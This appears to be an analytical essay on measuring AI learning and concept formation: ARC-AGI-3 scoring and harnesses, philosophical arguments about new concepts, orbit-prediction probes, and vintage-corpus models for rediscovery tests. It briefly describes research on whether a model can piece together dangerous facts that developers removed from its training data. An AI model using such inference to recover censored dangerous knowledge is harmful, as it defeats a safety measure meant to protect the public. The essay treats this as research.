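In a grid puzzle, someone has already chosen the examples. Version 3, released in March 2026, instead lets the player choose what to try.

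It consists of 135 games, of which 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize keeps them secret but has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. The last 55 are for the annual competition and are more tightly guarded. Each game's screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player can have up to five keys, an undo key, and the ability to click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

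The player gets no instructions. A model's prompt says only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and what format its replies should take. The player has to learn everything else by playing. A player might press a key and see a block shift by one square, then press another and see it stop at a line, and conclude that the block is the player's piece and the line is a wall. Clicking on a patch might rotate something on the far side of the screen. When the level ends, the player has to work out why, because the ending is the only sign of what the goal was. Later levels combine what earlier levels taught and usually add something new.

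The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different from one another, they judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. To exclude lucky wins, they ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve less than once in 10,000 tries. They made an exception for the first level, which serves as a tutorial and may be easy to solve by chance.

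An action is one turn that a player submits to the game. Reasoning, calculations and failed attempts that stay inside the model do not count as actions. Counting actions is the closest the series has come to measuring E. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls it the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series, since versions 1 and 2 recorded only whether a system solved a puzzle.

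### How a game is scored

Each completed level gets the score (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. Without it, the AI that took 20 actions would score 50%.

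The score for one level cannot exceed 115%, which an AI reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. This limit appears in both ARC Prize's documentation and the text of the paper. The formula in the April 2026 version of the paper instead limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but this appears to be a mistake.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. An AI that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

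Under these rules, an AI can score 100% while doing worse than the median human on one level, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median human on every level. Suppose that an AI scores 115% on each of the first four levels and 70% on the fifth. Its total is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70)/15, which is exactly 100%, even though it used about 20% more actions than the baseline on the hardest level. The rule is meant to allow this, since ARC Prize raised the limit from 100% to 115% in April 2026 so that one weak level would no longer spoil the score of an otherwise strong game.

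ARC Prize also stops a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full test of a frontier model costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the baseline is 10, the run stops at 50 actions, so the 1% in the example above cannot occur in an official result. The lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible.

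That is true for the level in question but not always for the game. An AI might need six times the baseline on the first of five levels, because it is slow to grasp what is going on, and then match people on the other four. It would score over 93% without the cut-off but zero with it. Such an AI would be an interesting learner, but the test cannot distinguish it from one that never learns.

### The human baseline

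ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They got no more instruction than the models, played each game once, and received $5 for every game they solved on top of a fixed fee. About ten people tried each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the slower of the two middle players sets the baseline. At launch, according to The Decoder, the baseline came from the second-best player of ten. ARC Prize replaced that rule in April because a lucky early choice could give that one player an unbeatable action count.

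The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each game on their first try, not that a typical person completes them all. In the published records of the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used these records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

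The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so on hard levels an AI is compared with a few of the more able or more patient players. A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance. The right comparison group depends on the claim being tested.

### From half a per cent to 99.9%

The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later the newest models had done no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose rapidly. The table shows results on different sets of games and with different harnesses. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns during a test.

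| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
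| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise.

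OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so at most about 42 screens fit within that limit, and a single late level can take a person 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

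This looks like a false failure for a test of learning. A person who plays one of these games remembers what she was thinking two moves ago, and nobody would expect her to learn much if she didn't. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the two settings are general ones that it uses in its ordinary products, and they contain no advice about games.

Other harnesses do contain such advice, or at least reflect knowledge of particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on the game BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that success on games the researchers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 was not among the three games the harness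 was built for, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The result better supports the paper's other conclusion, that the model could read the screen as a grid of numbers but had trouble using the information.

Astra's two results differ for much the same reason OpenAI found with Sol. The standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW notes that it uses documented features that any OpenAI customer can call. Rivals would need equivalent features for their own models, and some have built them. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

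ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, where "none" scored higher than "low". The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the best of six runs, but the six scores were so close that this hardly matters. The spread on the standard harness matters more, because reasoning effort made almost no difference when Astra could keep its train of thought. This suggests that the standard harness was largely testing how well Astra writes notes to itself.

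That is a real skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass without help from its provider. The standard harness also treats all companies' models alike, so it is better for ranking them. The result with the adapter is more relevant to whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience, because the system that learns is the model together with its memory.

### What the pass shows

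Astra learned the games faster than people do, by the measure that the series had worked towards for seven years. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model either fails to grasp a game or plays it in about as few actions as a person. It had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the order of its next moves.

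Anyone who claimed that current AI cannot work out the rules of a new, self-contained environment from a small amount of experience has to drop that claim or explain the result another way. Two other explanations are worth considering.

One possibility is that Astra replaced experience with computation. It took few actions but could consider each one at length without lowering its score. On the standard harness, the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Byrnes would count the moves a system imagines as well as the ones it makes. On the other hand, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter on the setting "none", so long deliberation on each move was apparently not essential, though that run was not cheap either.

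The other explanation is practice. The 25 public games show the format, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately gave them different mechanics, so this training would help less than it did with grid puzzles, but it would still raise P. The score rose from half a per cent to over 60% in six months, which could reflect a general advance, targeted training, or both. We can't tell which from the score alone, because the count starts at the first move of the game and leaves out everything before it.

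An examiner could partly separate the effects of practice from efficient learning by changing the prior knowledge that the games rely on. Dubey and colleagues slowed people down by disguising a game's familiar cues. A version of these games could go further and violate core knowledge, with objects that vanish when nothing touches them or walls that stop only moving things of one colour. If Astra's advantage came mostly from practice with ordinary games, its performance should drop more than people's. If the advantage survived, the case for efficient learning would be much stronger.

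ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of moves, unlike the real world. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In late October 2026 the news site EconoTimes wrote that neither score settles whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

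In the spring, ARC Prize had presented its human data as proof that AGI had not arrived. It can consistently treat a failure as proof and a pass as inconclusive, because that is how an entrance requirement works. But a series of tests that sets only entrance requirements can never show that AGI has arrived. The foundation says it studies the remaining gap between AI and people, and accepts that this gap keeps changing, so each version tests something that current systems do badly. That invites Demski's charge of cherry-picking. The foundation's best defence is that Chollet published the definition in 2019, that the foundation published the scoring rule before any model did well, and that it reported Astra's pass in full. It is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and whether it can innovate without a fixed goal.

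## Tests of whether a system forms new concepts

GPT-6 Astra invented a notation for each ARC-AGI-3 game. People who agreed on every detail of the notation could still disagree about whether the model had formed new concepts or just given short names to familiar ideas such as walls and switches, because nobody has settled what makes a concept new. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning never produces a new concept.

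### Fodor's argument and two replies

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor started from the usual account of how people learn a concept. Suppose an experimenter has a category in mind, such as cards that are green or square, and says whether each card belongs. The learner guesses a rule, checks it against the next card, and keeps it or tries another. But to consider the rule "green or square", she must already be able to think of green things, square things, and things that are one or the other. So she must have the concept she is supposed to be learning before she can test the right rule. She learns from the cards only which of her concepts the experimenter meant. Fodor concluded that learning cannot add to what a mind can express, and that the basic concepts must be there from the start.

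If he is right, people don't construct concepts in this strict sense either, so machines can't be missing an ability that people have.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), using the example of number. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and can tell a large set from a much larger one, but neither ability lets them think of exactly seven. Around the age of two, many children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they would a nonsense rhyme. When an adult asks such a child for one toy, she hands over one, but for any other number she grabs a handful. Months later she masters "two", and then "three". Usually before she turns four, she notices that each word in the list means one more object than the word before it, and she can then use every number word she can count to. Carey argues that the memorised words are placeholders,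 which the child later fills with meanings that neither of her infant abilities could express.

A follower of Fodor can answer that the child must have considered the hypothesis "the next word means one more", so she already had the ideas of "next" and "one more".

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of this step in *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (2012). The model starts with simple operations, such as checking whether a set has one member, removing a member, finding the next word in the counting list, and applying a procedure within itself. Its hypotheses are combinations of these operations. It prefers short ones, and weighs them against examples of sets paired with number words. It passes through roughly the same stages as children and then settles on this rule:

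*If the set has one member, say "one". Otherwise, take a member away, apply this rule to the rest, and say the word that comes next.*

Given three toys, the rule removes two, one at a time, labels the remaining toy "one", and counts back up through "two" to "three". It works for any set that the list of number words is long enough to count.

The model starts out biased against recursive rules (rules that apply themselves), so simpler rules are more probable at first. Suppose, for illustration, that the full recursive rule starts out a million times less probable than a rule that covers only the first three numbers and guesses among ten words for anything larger. Each correctly labelled set of more than three objects then favours the full rule by a factor of ten, so after six such sets the two rules are equally probable.

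Fodor could say that the model learned nothing new, since every operation in the rule was there from the start. But being able to express a rule is different from having found it. The rule has ten parts when written in the model's own language, and 20 building blocks can form 20^10, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten, though most make no sense. Similarly, Python can already express every program that anyone will ever write in it, but people still have to write them.

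A large enough neural network contains a circuit for almost anything, but Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks this is irrelevant unless training can find the circuit. Demski agrees that training has to be able to reach an idea and that the data has to favour it.

A test is therefore still possible under Fodor's argument, but the examiner has to say which recombinations count as new concepts. One reasonable standard would require that a concept's shortest definition, in terms of what the system already had, exceed a certain length, and that having the concept make other problems easier. "Red and smaller than a microwave" fails both requirements, because it joins two familiar ideas and helps with nothing else. The counting rule takes much more work to find, and a child who has it can go on to arithmetic. Measuring a definition's length, however, requires knowing what the system already had.

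### Four things a test can ask for

A test can check whether a system can attach a name to a concept it already has, use a concept that someone teaches it, infer a concept from examples, or invent one needed to solve a problem. People often treat success at one of these as success at all of them.

An invented board game shows the difference. Two players have pieces on a square grid. On each turn, a player captures any one enemy piece. Any piece left with no friendly piece directly above, below or beside it then comes off the board too. Call a piece "lent" if it is the only friendly neighbour of some other piece, so that capturing it wins at least two pieces. Suppose one player has these pieces, where the dot is an empty square:

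```
A B C . D E
```

B is lent because it is the only neighbour of both A and C. D and E are lent because each is the other's only neighbour. A and C are not lent because B has both of them as neighbours.

A system can answer "What do you call a piece that is another piece's only neighbour?" by matching the question to the definition, so this question tests only naming. A better question is "Which pieces are lent after the opponent captures C?" The answer is all four remaining pieces. A system that had only memorised the labels in the example would get this wrong, because A has become lent although neither it nor its neighbour has moved.

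A harder question is how small a group of two or more pieces can be if the next capture must never remove more than one piece. The answer is four, in a two-by-two block, because every piece there has two neighbours. The examiner can then change the rules so that diagonal neighbours also count, which reduces the answer to three pieces in an L shape. Benson-Tilsen complains, in part, that language models' concepts don't change to fit new circumstances, and changing the rules tests this on a small scale.

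To test inference, the examiner withholds the definition and shows positions with the lent pieces marked. If every example is a single row, the rule "next to the end of a row" fits as well as the intended one. A two-by-two block distinguishes the two rules, because all four of its pieces fit the wrong rule and none fit the intended one.

To test whether a system can invent the concept, the examiner asks it, without mentioning lent pieces, to arrange its pieces so that it loses no more than one to any capture. On a small board, a program can try every arrangement and find the block without forming a general idea. The examiner therefore needs to use boards too large to search, and then set different problems that the same idea would help solve, such as choosing which enemy piece to capture. A system that formed the concept on the first problem should need less work on the later ones.

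Lee gives an example of a person working this way. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad in the 1980s, worked through a problem from the 2024 contest. He tried simple cases, found a pattern, and failed to prove that it always held. More cases showed that it didn't, but also led him to more general patterns that he could prove. He habitually gives short names to ideas that turn out to be important. Lee argues that Newman was learning about the problem while he solved it.

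### What "Connecting the Dots" shows

Demski's evidence that current models can form concepts to some extent comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether a model could use hints left in other documents to work out a dangerous fact that developers had removed from its training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on data that implied a fact but never stated it.

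In one task, GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 distances between "City 50337", which was Paris, and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It then had to name the city, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Over five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

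In another task, the model learned 19 functions from examples that each gave one input and its output, such as f(19) = 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. It could then write code for most of the simple functions, but had trouble with more complicated ones. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, though it hadn't been trained to do this with these functions.

Benson-Tilsen's objection that the model only attached a label to something it already had fits the city task well. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris before the experiment, and it used the distances to match the label to that city.

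The objection fits some other tasks less well. In one, the training data mixed two functions, such as subtracting one and multiplying by three, without indicating that there were two. The data named neither function, although Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt format may have served as a name. The models picked the correct pair from a list more often than the baseline, but still did poorly. In another task, which used biased coins, telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance required at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model gave which of these coins it had trained on.

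So the experiment shows that the models can infer facts from scattered examples, which is more than naming, but not that they can construct a concept far from anything they had. Every hidden fact was a place, a number or a short formula that they could already express. The models also did well when Treutlein and colleagues tried unusual constants, as in x + 883. They were therefore unlikely to be recalling familiar examples, but adding a constant is still a familiar operation. A better sign of a usable concept would be the ability to build on it. When the models had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even after practice at combining other functions.

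Fodor's argument is also a problem for Benson-Tilsen. A child who learns what "seven" means also connects a word to something she built from mental elements she already had. Unless Benson-Tilsen can say which kinds of building count, his reason for disqualifying the model would disqualify the child too. His example of chairs suggests an answer, since he thinks the child has grouped chairs together before anyone supplies the word. An examiner could test for this by giving a system unlabelled material and checking whether it finds a useful grouping before any name appears. The task with two unnamed functions is a crude version of this test.

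Benson-Tilsen and Demski never settled the matter. Benson-Tilsen suggested that Demski had skimmed the paper and believed too much of it. Demski replied that he had not read it but had talked to its author.

The models in the experiment are also old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which fits Demski's expectation that the ability will grow. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed at three. This is consistent with Lee's 2024 claim that models could not learn new concepts from a prompt. But GPT-3.5 had to answer without reasoning in writing, and later models that reason this way have inferred the rules of unfamiliar ARC puzzles from a few examples.

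### Whether a network that predicts orbits finds Newton's law

Another approach is to train a network on data with a known underlying concept and see whether the network finds it. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

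Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict forces. If its predictions already relied on force, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn which quantity to predict. The network had not been trained on physics books, so it must have formed any concept of force from the orbits. The test could therefore show whether it had formed a concept, whereas such a test would normally show only whether a system could name one.

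Researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used a larger set of systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the bodies. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

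A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the force arguably can't be worked out from the path alone. To address this in the formula search, Vafa and colleagues showed the network two true force values from each test system, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses.

The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had retained enough information about the board to do its original task.

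Predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's concept either, since Kepler predicted them without it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what the network had learned instead. They first found a problem with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and it could not compute a force without accurate distances.

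Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network received. They then used a linear probe to search for a weighted sum of a network's internal activations that matches a chosen quantity.

In networks given 100 past positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. In networks given two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. The first group had learned something like Kepler's account, and the second something like Newton's.

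A standard approximation for moving bodies explains why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The rest comes from the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration to predict accurately. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it, which Liu and colleagues found gives better predictions.

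This is a small example of a concept appearing because a problem requires it, but the researchers helped a great deal. They knew that Newton's equation requires two positions. They also gave every orbit the same central mass, so the networks never had to learn the effect of mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone already knows to look for, and that their networks never produce an explicit law.

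Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network can use it elsewhere, the ability that Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. So the 2025 result doesn't rule out that transformers can represent Newton's force, though the 2026 result doesn't show that they find it without help.

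### Teaching a model many invented concepts

In 2023, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether a model could learn concepts missing from its training data. The reader had a wide variety of concepts in mind and would have let the model ask clarifying questions about each.

Using many concepts makes it less likely that the model passes because it had already learned one of them. The examiner also needs to know how well the model would do without the lesson. If it answers 70% of the questions correctly after the lesson and 60% without it, the lesson added only 10 percentage points. A stronger check is to teach different versions of a concept in separate sessions. In the board game, a model taught that only pieces above, below and beside count as neighbours should answer that the smallest safe group has four pieces, while a model taught that diagonals also count should answer three. If the model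 gives the same answer in both sessions, it is not using the lesson.

The examiner also has to choose between teaching by definition and teaching by example. If the test supplies both, a model may rely on the examples alone, as in the Kalamang experiments.

Benson-Tilsen would say that anything a teacher can explain in a paragraph must combine ideas the model already has. That is a fair limit on the proposal, which tests whether a model can use a concept and draw inferences from it, but not whether it can invent one. An examiner can still measure how far a model's ability extends by using definitions that range from three parts to fifteen and comparing where the model starts to fail with where people do. People should get enough time, because another reader suspected that they need weeks or months to absorb a new way of thinking.

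The same reader doubted that inventing concepts matters much. He argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so an AI that used existing ones skilfully could still become far more capable than people. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't think models used existing concepts skilfully. If the reader is right, tests meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities should focus more on how well models use concepts than on whether they invent them.

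### Certifying that a concept is new

The concept of a lent piece already exists in graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. A point with only one neighbour is called a leaf, and the leaf's neighbour is called a support vertex. If each piece is a point and lines join neighbouring pieces, "lent" means the same as "support vertex". A frontier model's training data almost certainly includes text about support vertices. The obvious variation, a piece that is the only neighbour of two or more others, is called a strong support vertex.

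Anyone who invents a concept for a test runs this risk, because a frontier model has trained on a large share of what people have written. Searching the training data for the word "lent" would not help, since the same idea can appear in other words. Most companies don't publish their training data anyway.

Removing a concept from the training data is no more reliable. The angular momentum proposal showed how hard it is to decide what to remove, and *Connecting the Dots* suggests that even if developers deleted every statement of an idea, a model might piece it together from what was left. That would count as success in a test of concept formation, even though it would defeat an attempt to censor dangerous knowledge. But the examiner would first have to rule out that the developers had missed a few statements.

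A computer could generate concepts at random. Twenty building blocks can form about 3 × 10^19 sequences of 15, more than a million times the number of tokens in a corpus of 20 trillion, so the corpus can't contain most of them. But almost all random concepts are useless, and a useless concept can't test whether a system invents what a problem requires. People are most likely to have already found the short, useful ones.

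The orbit experiments avoid the problem because the researchers generated all the training data themselves. But their networks can do almost nothing beyond the orbit tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what a frontier model could invent.

Benson-Tilsen accepts independent reinvention of a concept, but this is still hard to test because nobody can establish that the concept was absent from a frontier model's training data.

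An examiner can estimate how much a model gains from having met a concept before by pairing each invented concept with a less natural one. The second definition would be about as long as the first but include an arbitrary condition, for example that a piece counts as a neighbour only if it has never moved. If the model does much better with the more natural concept, it may be relying on something it has read. People would probably find the less natural concept harder too, so the examiner would have to compare the model's drop in score with theirs.

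## Discovery as a test

Developers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by training a model only on text from before a concept existed. If the model then arrives at the concept, it either formed the concept itself or found it in later text that got past the filter. An examiner can also ask for a discovery that nobody has made yet. No known answer can then leak into the training data, but experts have to judge how new the result is and how much of it came from the machine.

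### Rediscovering relativity

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk that describes the models of 2024 as current, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models on text up to a chosen year and asking them to reinvent later ideas. A model trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. For a model with a cutoff of 1600, the later ideas would include Newton's laws, the theory of evolution and probability theory. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a cheaper version that tests an ordinary model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data.

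Demis Hassabis made the best-known proposal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

The corpus's cutoff year affects what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A complete corpus up to 1911 contains this idea, which was the starting point of general relativity. The model would have to do the next four years of work, much of which went into finding suitable mathematics. If the corpus ended in 1906, the model would also have to find the starting point.

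In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't supply the starting point of a discovery. Einstein once drew discovery as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those against experience. Zahavy says that Einstein could not have deduced the axioms of general relativity, because deduction starts from axioms, and could not have reached them by induction (generalising from many observations), because there was too little data. He concludes that Einstein used abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, and that language models are structurally incapable of it. But he accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive part if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

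Zahavy makes a good case that relativity needed more than deduction and induction, but his argument is weaker when applied to what models can do. A model that solves an unfamiliar ARC puzzle also proposes explanations from a few examples and discards the ones that fail. Zahavy could reply that those explanations come from a narrow range, whereas Einstein had to decide which accepted assumptions of physics to give up. That makes Einstein's task harder, but it doesn't establish that a model lacks the mechanism altogether.

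### Models with an old education

An examiner can't simulate the test by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell it from real period prose. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from random weights on old text alone.

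The table compares three of the larger ones with a modern model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish text from before 1918. Those for TypewriterLM come from the same paper and from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe the third model in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It was the largest such model they knew of in April 2026.

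| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Tokens | Compared with 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 80 billion | 250 times less |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Before 1913 | 54 billion | 370 times less |
| talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | 260 billion | 77 times less |

None of these projects has reported anything like a rediscovery of relativity. The most direct attempt is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report on a *Nature* feature, Hla gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's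 idea that light comes in packets. The model did not develop this further, and most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics without showing any understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

One good answer among many bad ones is hard to interpret. Physicists had argued for two centuries before 1900 about whether light consists of particles or waves, so a model that repeats fragments of that debate will sometimes sound like Einstein. The examiner would need to know how often the model uses separate pulses to explain unrelated effects.

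Levine and colleagues tried an easier task. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and did far worse than a model of the same design trained on the web, but the results improved slowly with model size. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

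Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, which undo other functions. The model might instead have tried small changes until one worked, since it had 100 tries and a plus sign has few obvious replacements. Decoding tasks that require a longer change, or whose examples contain no nearly correct function, would help separate these explanations.

### When later text gets in

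Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, was contaminated with modern text, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An archive may give a modern document the wrong date, or an old book may come with a modern introduction and footnotes. Their filter missed enough of this text that an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to Zhang, the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

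Leaks can also enter after pretraining. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers, and then trained it on conversations with another modern model. An earlier version trained this way answered in bulleted lists. A grader that knows relativity could similarly reward answers that lean towards it, even without being told to. Examiners can avoid this by testing the model without any training beyond pretraining, although it will be worse at following instructions.

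*A Language Model from 1913* checks for leaks of later text into a training corpus using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures the probability a model assigns to each event's description and whether the model can recall the event when asked. A model with a clean corpus should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events and recall few of them. This method can catch a corpus that is full of later history, but it can't rule out a single footnote explaining curved space, which would matter more to a test of relativity than a thousand news reports about Roosevelt.

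Old text also has the opposite fault of omitting some of what people knew by the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on year-by-year histories, which gradually became harder for the model to predict, starting well before 1840. The court chronicles in its corpus stop at 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. Scientific journals appear faster than court chronicles, but a corpus that ends in 1911 will still contain less discussion of the physics of 1910 than of the physics of 1890. A physicist of 1911 would have needed the recent work most.

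The language of the corpus matters for the same reason. Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English. Evans points out that developers could also make the opposite mistake by combining texts that no scholar of the time could have read together, such as Chinese and European books from 1500.

Evans doubts that anyone can remove every leak, because people decide what to preserve according to what later turned out to matter. An obscure paper that anticipated relativity is more likely to be in a digital archive than an equally obscure paper that led nowhere. The selection of documents therefore gives clues to the answer even when every document has the right date.

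### Clues in the question

Hla also gave Machina Mirabilis Einstein's closed-box thought experiment, in the familiar version with a lift. Deriving general relativity from it would have been remarkable, but would not have been the jump that Zahavy considers essential.

Less obvious clues are hard to avoid. In 1911 physicists had many unexplained observations, and most did not lead to a new theory of gravity. If the examiner mentions three of them, the model no longer has to work out which ones matter. If only one of 1,000 equally plausible puzzles leads to the discovery, naming it gives the model log2(1,000) bits of information, or about ten. An examiner can measure this help by giving clues one at a time, from vague to specific, and recording how many the model needs. Good physics students who don't know the theory could get the same clues for comparison.

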